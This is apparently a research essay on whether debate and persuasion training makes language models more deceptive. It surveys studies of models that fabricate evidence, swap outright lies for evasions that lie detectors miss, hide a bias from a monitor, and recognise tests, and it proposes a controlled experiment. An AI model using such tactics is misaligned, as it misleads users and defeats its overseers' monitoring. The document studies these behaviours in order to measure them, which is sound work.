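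None of these figures come from self-play. In the main run, the model controlled one player, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model controlled its teammates, and Gemma controlled the other team. He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams. After 40 updates, the self-play model won 68.6% of its matches against Gemma on the three training games, about the same as the main run at that point, although the self-play model had never faced Gemma in training.

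Self-play can therefore teach skills that work on a new opponent, but it isn't clear that it taught deception. The 68.6% combines both sides, and most of the gain may have come from the majority side. The self-play run also collapsed at around 90 updates, when the model began writing until it reached the length limit. The main run's result for hidden players is not a result about self-play debate.

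### When the game is over

He and colleagues also gave the model from their main run a test called AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one conversation, a product has a known fault in its zipper. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna played the human in 290 conversations and judged the replies:

| Version of the model | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
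| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

A partial lie conceals the problem or gives an evasive answer. Reinforcement made outright falsehoods much less common, but it didn't make the model more truthful. Partial lies took their place. (The differences in truthfulness after imitation are not statistically significant.)

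These results are some evidence against the fear that practising deception in one setting makes a model deceive more everywhere, since the fully trained model answered truthfully more often than the untrained one. But its deception shifted from false statements towards vague replies, which is worrying. A customer who is told that the zipper has no known faults can discover that this is false, and may be able to hold the company to the claim. A vague reply is harder to challenge, and a lie detector built to find false statements could miss it.

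The same preference for claims that are hard to refute appeared in both the games and these conversations, even though the hidden side's higher win rate didn't carry over to a new opponent. So a habit can carry over to new settings even when the success that reinforced it doesn't. But some of the shift may come from a judge counting silence as concealment, since the model did nothing on about 4% of its turns after reinforcement, compared with 0.1% after imitation.

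### Rewards for moving votes

Wins and losses may be too crude a reward to teach deception reliably. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found that training on outcomes alone gave erratic results. In Werewolf, which is much like Mafia, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, they kept the model in one role throughout training. It clearly improved as the Assassin, who can win by identifying Merlin, but not as the Minion, who has to mislead the group over a whole game.

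They then rewarded a narrower effect. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf's team wins. The model playing the Minion chose another player as a scapegoat and earned reward when the others voted for that player and spared the Werewolf. All five models got better at this. The Werewolf team's win rate rose by 48% with DeepSeek-7B as the Minion, 16.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, and between 4% and 6% with the other three. Qwen2.5-7B improved in all four repeated runs, so the effect isn't due to chance in a single run.

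Debate rewards resemble this narrower reward more than the result of a long game with many players. A debater earns reward for moving a judge towards a particular answer, and the verdict depends on only a few speeches. The erratic results from training on wins and losses therefore offer little reassurance about debate.

The Minion's voters were fixed models, so this wasn't self-play either. Zhang and colleagues tested a trained model playing the honest side against nine unfamiliar opponents, and it won between 72% and 96% of its games. But they don't report whether the Minion could steer voters it hadn't trained with. Results from He and colleagues suggest that it might struggle to.

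*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that a model trained on these games can deceive people. Its 72-billion-parameter model controlled all the werewolves in ten games against human players and won seven. With so few games, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, but each human player had already played more than a thousand games.

Ye and colleagues first trained the model on records of expert play and on written advice, including tips on how a werewolf can pose as the Seer, a villager who can discover other players' roles. The model then practised with a changing mix of other models. They avoided relying on self-play because they found it led to rigid strategies that generalised poorly. We can't tell from the ten games how much of the model's skill came from imitation and how much from practice, but both stages exposed it to more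 variety than a single fixed opponent would.

### Recognising an error and convincing a judge

If any model that can identify the truth could also persuade easily, a critic that can recognise mistakes should quickly learn to convince a judge of them. Kenton and colleagues tested something close to this by freezing Alice and training Bob, the critic, with the answer key. In one version, Bob was rewarded for correctly saying whether Alice's answer was right. In the other, Bob was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to defend Alice's answer when it was right and refute it when it was wrong.

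Bob learned to classify Alice's answers reasonably well, including on new problems, but made only slow progress at convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to persuade. They caution that the two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the result still suggests that a persuasive debater needs more than knowing who is right. In Zhang and colleagues' games, models similarly learned to infer hidden roles more reliably than to steer votes.

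This weakens the argument that a model able to track truth already has what it needs to deceive. If persuading a judge is a separate skill that takes a lot of practice, then debate training supplies some of that practice. But a judge that is hard to persuade should also be hard to persuade of a falsehood. Kenton and colleagues think that convincing the judge of the truth is harder to learn than exploiting its blind spots, which would be worrying. However, they didn't train a critic whose reward depended on the judge reaching the wrong verdict, so the comparison is still a guess.

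Arcadia Alignment found that choosing the most damaging of ten critiques barely changed the accuracy of solutions. This result bears more directly on the sampling question, and a skeptic might take it to mean that training a critic adds little to what it can already do.

The earlier arithmetic shows why that conclusion would be too strong. If one critique in a hundred contains a trick that always fools the judge, picking the best of ten will select it nearly 10% of the time. If one in a million contains it, the chance is only one in 100,000. Selection can reveal fairly common tricks, but it can't make a rare one more common over many updates. The experiment also measured the accuracy of the chosen solutions, which could stay the same even if a critic became better at misleading the judge.

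These critics had another handicap, which training might remove. The researchers turned off the model's private reasoning to save money, so a critic often announced several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust it. Even so, optimising the critic had a significant effect on some individual questions.

### How far the skill travels

The game studies suggest that a model trained by reinforcement against one fixed opponent mostly learns that opponent's weaknesses. A model that has learned to fool Gemma is not a good liar in general, and I expect much of what a debater learns about one judge to be equally narrow. Imitating skilled players and practising with varied partners seem more likely to produce deception that works on unfamiliar targets.

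Self-play debate falls between these cases because the judge is usually fixed but the opponent improves along with the debater. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters seem to have relied less on one judge's quirks than the models trained without an opponent did, so facing an opponent may also make deceptive skill more general.

Training with several different judges should make it harder for a debater to win by exploiting one judge's quirks. But the deceptive tactics that still earned reward would be those that work on many audiences, so the debater might lie successfully less often while learning tactics that transfer better to new audiences. Nobody has shown that this happens in debate, though the success of varied practice in Werewolf makes it plausible.

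Narrow skill can still be harmful. Kenton and colleagues think it would be natural for developers to use an older model as the judge when they train a newer one. If the same older model, or a closely related one, also monitors the new model after release, a debater whose skill is limited to fooling its judge can also fool its monitor.

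## Experiments that could settle the dispute

Researchers don't yet know whether debate training makes a model better at lying to other audiences, or makes it lie more often outside debates. To find out, they would have to train copies of one model in several ways and give every copy the same tests of deception outside debate. Nobody has run the full study proposed here, although several groups have tried parts of it.

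### Five arms from one checkpoint

Every copy of the model starts from the same checkpoint, a saved version of its weights. The copies go into five groups, or arms, which differ in what earns reward.

| Arm | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Assigned-side debate | Convincing the judge of an assigned answer, true or false |
| Generator and critic | Convincing the judge that a solution is right (generator) or wrong (critic) |
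| Single player | Convincing the same judge, with no opponent |
| Verified rewards | Matching the answer key |
| No further training | Nothing |

The four trained arms should use the same problems, so every problem needs an answer key, even though only one arm uses the key in training. Assigned-side debate also needs a plausible wrong answer to each problem, which could be the starting model's most common mistake.

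The main comparison is between the generator-and-critic arm and the single player. This is closest to the choice developers face, so it measures how much risk debate adds over a realistic alternative.

The arm with verified rewards is needed because almost any training has side effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after fine-tuning on entirely correct medical advice. If researchers compared debaters only with the untrained model, they could mistake this kind of side effect for an effect of debate.

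If there were money for it, I would add a sixth arm in which the critic has its own weights. Kenton and colleagues note that separate weights would double the memory that training needs. But if lying outside debate rose only when the two roles shared weights, developers would know that behavior learned in the critic role was carrying over to the generator, and they could prevent this by giving the critic separate weights and discarding it after training.

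### Matching the amount of training

Kenton and colleagues have already trained three of these arms from one checkpoint. But to keep the two-player training stable, they cut the debaters' learning rate to a quarter of the single player's, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. After the same number of steps, the debate-trained model may therefore have changed less than the single player. If it also lied less, the smaller change might fully explain the difference.

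To measure how far a model has moved, the experimenters can collect its replies to ordinary prompts and compute

distance = average of ln(P_trained(reply) / P_start(reply))

Each P is the probability that one version of the model gives to the reply. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero if training hasn't changed the replies.

Two arms will rarely match on both computation and distance, so the experimenters should save many checkpoints and compare the arms separately at equal computation, equal distance, and equal accuracy on new problems. If debate has to change a model more than the alternative does to make it equally accurate, any extra lying that comes with the change is a real drawback of debate, even if it disappears when the distances match.

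### Skill at lying to new judges

To test skill, the experimenters should have models from every arm argue for claims that the starting model reliably recognises as false. The judges should include people and models from several developers, none of whom played any part in the training. Some judges should also question the model arguing the claim over several turns.

Each model should argue for true claims as well as false ones. If debate training raises a model's success by 10 points on both, the training has taught it to persuade in general. That is still dangerous, because the additional false claims people believe do the same harm, but it is a different finding from a gain that appears only when the model lies.

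Some models will refuse to lie or will lie half-heartedly, so a simple comparison could make them look less skilled than they are. The experimenters therefore have to try equally hard to elicit lies from every arm, with the same number of prompts to choose from, the same number of attempts and the same brief fine-tuning on examples of lying. They should choose the best prompt separately for each arm. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found, on a different task, that prompts chosen for their success on one model could do little better than chance on another.

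The deception score should depend on what the judge ends up believing. Abdulhai and colleagues compared five automatic measures of deception with human ratings. Their belief misalignment score, which tracks how far a conversation moves the listener from the truth, had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

Experimenters could also count the attempts each arm needs before a lie succeeds, or the fine-tuning updates it needs before half its lies work. If the debaters start ahead but the other arms catch up within 20 updates, debate has saved a fraudster very little effort, but if the others are still behind after thousands of updates, it has in practice created a skill.

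### Lying when nobody asked for it

The tests of propensity to deceive should use ordinary tasks, such as summarising a document, reporting search results or answering a customer, in which the model could gain from a falsehood but is not told to lie. AI-LieDar, which gives an assistant a reason to hide bad news, is a reasonable starting point.

Each task needs a control version in which a falsehood would gain the model nothing. Shkolnikov suggests comparing a trading agent that denies an illegal trade it made, which protects its profits, with one that confesses to a trade it never made. A model that makes both errors equally often is just unreliable. If it mostly makes the profitable error, it probably does so partly because misleading someone benefits it.

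It is harder to tell whether a model is deceiving strategically or out of habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and earned reward when the final decisions favoured certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been hiding its bias on purpose, or it might have picked up a habit. An experiment could distinguish the two by changing the situation slightly, for example by telling the model that its listener can already see the truth.

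### When a model stops recognising its own inventions

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and training can make tests of the model's beliefs unreliable. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen3 models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The model had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict. Its reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the experimenters could identify evidence the model had made up.

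When the juror started out sceptical, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 updates. They also became substantially more common in Abdulhai and colleagues' house-selling and nutrition conversations, which were not part of the training. This is the best evidence so far that rewarding persuasion can make a model less honest in new settings. But the prosecutor had no opponent, so the experiment can't show what debate would add or prevent.

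Wei and colleagues then showed the models some of these fabrications and asked whether they were facts of the case. The longer a model had trained, the more of the same fabrications it accepted as true. The models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately.

This could make a count of lies misleading. Suppose a model makes 100 false statements before training and recognises 80 of them as false. After training it makes 150 and recognises 75. The number of lies has fallen from 80 to 75, although the number of false statements has risen by half. Experimenters should therefore test whether the starting model, as well as the trained one, recognises each falsehood, and report separately those that only the starting model recognises. They should also record answers that mislead without being false, because He et al. found that training on hidden-role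 games replaced outright falsehoods with evasions.

### Testing with reasoning switched off

Many current models reason step by step before they answer, and developers can shorten the reasoning or switch it off to save money. Kaplan found that this setting can completely change the result of a test. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of which was harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. One set of questions tested whether a model would decline to expand its resources or influence beyond what its task required.

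With reasoning on, the first model gave the good answer 1 percentage point less often than the second, well within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. About 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, hid around four-fifths of the change. Kaplan offers several possible explanations without settling on one. The reasoning didn't seem to conceal bad intentions, since it was about as well aligned as the answers.

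A debate-trained model could pass every honesty test when it reasons but fail the same tests when it doesn't, so the models in every arm should be tested both with and without reasoning.

### Internal signs and honesty training

Experimenters could use persona vectors to look for a change in a model's character even if it has not lied. They would give the models in each arm everyday prompts that give no motive to deceive, and measure how far the models' internal activity had moved along directions associated with deception.

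These readings are sensitive but easy to misinterpret. In Kaplan's experiment, the reading for power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful advice, even where the model's reasoned answers hadn't changed. But training on correct advice had already moved that reading about twice as far as the harmful advice later did, without making the model behave worse on these questions. A change in the debate arms therefore means little unless it is larger than the change in the arm with verified rewards.

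Afterwards, every arm should get identical honesty training, because developers would normally try to correct a dishonest model before releasing it. The type of training matters. Wei and colleagues taught their prosecutors to recognise fabricated evidence almost perfectly, but the models kept using manipulative tactics about as often as before. Penalising the tactics cut their use by more than half, though it reduced coercive language more than it reduced distortions of fact.

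Tests after honesty training have to go beyond chat. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a model look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Experimenters could also count how many training updates it takes to bring the lying back. If it returns after ten updates, the honesty training probably only hid it.

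### What each side should predict

| Measure | If debate adds little | If debate adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that convince new judges | Debaters do no better than the single player | Debaters do better, especially under questioning |
| Attempts or updates needed for a fixed success rate | Similar in all arms | Far fewer for debaters |
| Unprompted lying outside debate | No more than the single player | More than the single player |
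| Deception-related persona vectors | No more movement than in the other trained arms | Extra movement, even on everyday prompts |
| After honesty training | Any difference disappears | The difference remains or quickly returns |

The results could easily be mixed. I think debaters would most likely become somewhat better at lying to new judges but wouldn't lie much more often in ordinary use. Skeptics would then be wrong that debate adds no skill at deception, but mostly right that it doesn't make models more inclined to deceive.

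A higher win rate against the judge the debaters trained with would not help settle the dispute. Both sides expect it, and it could come from better arguments, better lies or a trick that works only on that judge. Win rates in self-play are even less informative, because both players improve together. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by matching players from different stages of training, and found that the critic seemed to stop improving after roughly a quarter of the steps and the generator after about 40%. This doesn't show whether either player had learned to deceive.

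Catching another critic inventing quotations in a debate would not settle the dispute either. Finding that debaters lie more than the untrained model would settle it only if they also lie more than the single player.

### Whether stronger models have less to learn

Researchers can test the two views by repeating the study on several sizes of the same model. If a capable model already has most of what it needs to lie, debate should add less deceptive ability to a strong model than to a weak one. If the opposing view is right, the gain should stay the same or grow with model size, since a stronger model can find more ways to exploit a judge.

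He and colleagues' games show what such results might look like, though their win rates combine the honest and the hidden sides. These are the rates against the model that served as the training opponent:

| Model size | Games used in training: before and after reinforcement | New games: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 49% → 81% | 33% → 37% |
| 4 billion | 57% → 81% | 40% → 54% |
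| 32 billion | 61% → 82% | 48% → 56% |

On the games used in training, the gain shrank from 32 points for the smallest model to 21 for the largest, as a skeptic would predict. But all three models finished at nearly the same level, so they may have been approaching a ceiling. On new games, the 4-billion-parameter model gained the most, and there was no clear trend with model size.

Self-play debate can seem to add less deceptive ability to stronger models simply because their success rates have less room to rise. A rise in successful lies from 20% to 40% is four times as large, in percentage points, as a rise from 90% to 95%. The two are much closer in terms of odds, which increase by factors of 2.7 and 2.1. Experimenters should report both scales and use judges that even the strongest model often fails to fool.

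Experimenters also have to decide whether to strengthen the training judge as the debaters get stronger. A fixed judge would be easier for larger models to fool, which could hide a real decline in how much debate teaches them. Running the comparison once with a fixed judge and once with a judge that grows with the debaters would separate the two effects.

### Hiding the assignment

Another experiment could test the claim that a debater is only playing a part. One group of models trains normally, with a prompt that assigns a side. A second group writes its speeches with the same prompt, but the experimenters delete the assignment before they update the weights. Training then reinforces each speech as if the model had chosen to argue for that answer. Both groups produce their speeches in the same way, so they differ only in whether the prompt includes the assignment during the weight update.

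| Extra lying outside debate with the assignment | Without it | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Practising false arguments doesn't spread |
| None | Some | The assigned role protects the model |
| Some | More | The role protects it only partly |
| Some | The same amount | The role makes no difference, so the persona theory is missing something |

The result in the first row would be best for skeptics, and the one in the second row would be best for developers, because they would learn from it how to run debates safely.

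A model is less likely to argue for a wrong answer when it has not been assigned to, so learning to do so without the assignment may change the model more. The experimenters should therefore compare the two groups at the same distance from the starting model. Some test prompts should also resemble debates, for example by asking the model to review another model's work, because behaviour that a role has suppressed can reappear in a similar context.

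### How many prompts

Suppose that the single player lies in 5% of conversations and the debater in 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts that each arm needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first number in the formula comes from the significance level and the second from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.08, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,060.

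Existing tests are much smaller. He et al. used 290 AI-LieDar conversations for each version of their model. With that many, a study could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if the rate reached about 11% or more.

When lies are rare, detecting an increase takes more prompts unless the increase is very large. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 prompts per arm. Detecting a tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1% takes roughly 1,060 per arm, although the sample-size formula is unreliable when one arm is expected to produce only about one lie.

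Skeptics need a different calculation, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. If the models in both arms really lie 5% of the time, the experiment needs about 900 prompts per arm for the same 80% chance of showing that the difference is smaller than 3 points in either direction.

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, but rewordings of one question are not. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between rewordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so an experiment that needs 1,060 independent prompts could need nearly 3,200 reworded ones. Kaplan also points out that a widely used test of emergent misalignment has only eight questions. Collecting more answers to those questions does not increase the number of independent prompts.

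Kaplan's check for false alarms is worth copying. Each model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers had to be zero. On the questions about self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 points and was statistically significant for 2 of the 40 models, the number expected by chance.

### How many training runs

Testing a trained model on a thousand prompts can give a precise estimate of how often that model lies. But a second training run with the same settings might have produced a model that learned different ways to deceive. More prompts can't average out this variation between runs, because all the answers come from the same run.

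He and colleagues trained ten models with the same recipe. After 240 updates, their win rates on new games had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Luck in the 360 games each model played could account for a standard deviation of up to 2.6 points, which leaves at least about 2 points for differences between the runs (√(3.3² − 2.6²) = 2.0). Nobody knows how much the rate of lying varies between debate runs, so the table gives a range. It assumes 1,060 prompts per run.

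| Standard deviation between runs | Smallest rise from 5% that one run per arm can detect | Runs per arm needed to detect a 3-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.0 points | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 18 |

(The middle column assumes that the experimenters already know how much runs vary. The last column allows for having to estimate it.)

If runs vary by 2 points, even unlimited prompts would reduce the 8.5 only to 7.9. Variation between runs also affects the internal readings. Kaplan found that two training runs could differ by about 20% of the full effect on some traits, while changing the test prompts made a difference of only 1% to 3%.

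Ten runs for each of the four trained arms, plus ten with the assignment hidden, would make 50 runs for one model size and 150 for three. Testing whether the increment shrinks with size means comparing two differences, which doubles the variance, so each arm would need about twice as many prompts and runs to detect a 3-point change. A sensible first step would be a pilot with three or four runs per arm to measure how much results vary between runs.

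### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-model developer did best.

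Telling a model that it is talking to real users doesn't reliably stop it from suspecting a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that under such a prompt, models still thought they were being evaluated 15% to 55% of the time. Prompts written in the style of an AI researcher made them more suspicious. Researchers can fix the wording, but the task itself may still reveal the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some dangerous behaviour is possible only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't yet do, so a model given such a job has good reason to suspect a test.

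If models recognised tests equally often in every arm, this would mostly make the study less sensitive. Suppose models recognise half of all tests and never lie when they do. True lying rates of 5% and 8% would then appear as 2.5% and 4%, and the study would need about 2,200 prompts per arm instead of 1,060.

The problem would be worse if debate made models better at recognising tests, which seems quite possible, since debaters practise working out what a judge wants. If the single player recognised 50% of the tests and the debater 69%, both would appear to lie 2.5% of the time, and the data would show no effect of debate.

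The experimenters should therefore measure separately in each arm how well the model recognises tests. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions can underestimate this ability, so each arm needs questions that suit its model. They also found that which model wrote the real conversations accounted for 11% of the variance in the scores, so the model in each arm should judge conversations that it or a closely related model wrote.

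Experiments could also examine the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it studied distinguish evaluation from deployment somewhere in that activity. Kaplan describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Making the same adjustment to debaters could show whether they are hiding anything, although it might also have side effects.

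Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but the most test-like ones showed at least as much change as the others. This is mildly reassuring about small models with no particular reason to hide, but less so about models trained to impress a judge.

### Judges with the same blind spots

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data. A new judge from the same model family might be deceived in the same ways, and its verdicts would then lead researchers to overestimate how well the lies work on everyone else.

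The experimenters can check whether judges' mistakes coincide. If three judges each believe 30% of the lies and their mistakes are unrelated, about 3% of the lies should fool all three (0.3³). If the real figure is 20%, the judges share blind spots and are little better than a single judge. Some lies are more convincing than others, so the figure should be moderately above 3% even without shared blind spots. Human judges are the best safeguard, but they are too expensive to use for every claim.

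The models that label answers as honest or dishonest have a similar weakness. Kaplan argues that a consistent error by such a model should cancel out when the model scores the same arm before and after training, unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots. This argument is sensible for most kinds of fine-tuning but weaker for debate, which rewards a model for finding the blind spots of a judge much like the labelling model. Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the answers that the model labels honest.

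### Small models in place of large ones

A study with 150 training runs would have to use fairly small models, whose results could overstate or understate the effect of debate on frontier models. Debate may seem to add more skill to a small model because it starts out worse at deception. But narrow training may also change a small model's character less. Kaplan cites work by Chua and colleagues, who found that training on harmful medical advice had much weaker effects on an 8-billion-parameter model than on one with 32 billion. Small models are also probably worse at recognising tests, so their answers may be more candid.

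Testing three model sizes would at least reveal a trend. I would trust that trend more than any single number, but I would still want a few runs on a model close to the frontier before relying on it.

### Which parts exist already

| Study | What it trained | Deception tests outside the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Assigned-side debaters and lone persuaders | None |
| Kenton and colleagues | Generator and critic, single player, verified rewards | None |
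| Wei and colleagues | Lone persuaders | Fabrications in two new settings, but no debate arm |
| He and colleagues | Players of hidden-role games, including self-play | AI-LieDar, but not for the self-play model |

Two of the studies trained debaters and two others looked for lying outside debate, but none did both. Kenton and colleagues plan to continue their work, and Arcadia Alignment describes its experiment as the first output of a research programme on debate, which it began partly out of concern that models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. Neither group has announced a study that combines these arms with these measures.

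The easiest next step would be for Google DeepMind to give honesty tests to the models that Kenton and colleagues have already trained, if it has kept them. The paper reports four debate runs, three single-player runs and one with verified rewards. If runs vary by 2 points, that is enough to detect whether the debate models lie more often than the single-player models by at least about 6 points. The tests could be done in days, and they would be the first direct measurement of whether models trained to debate lie more outside debates.
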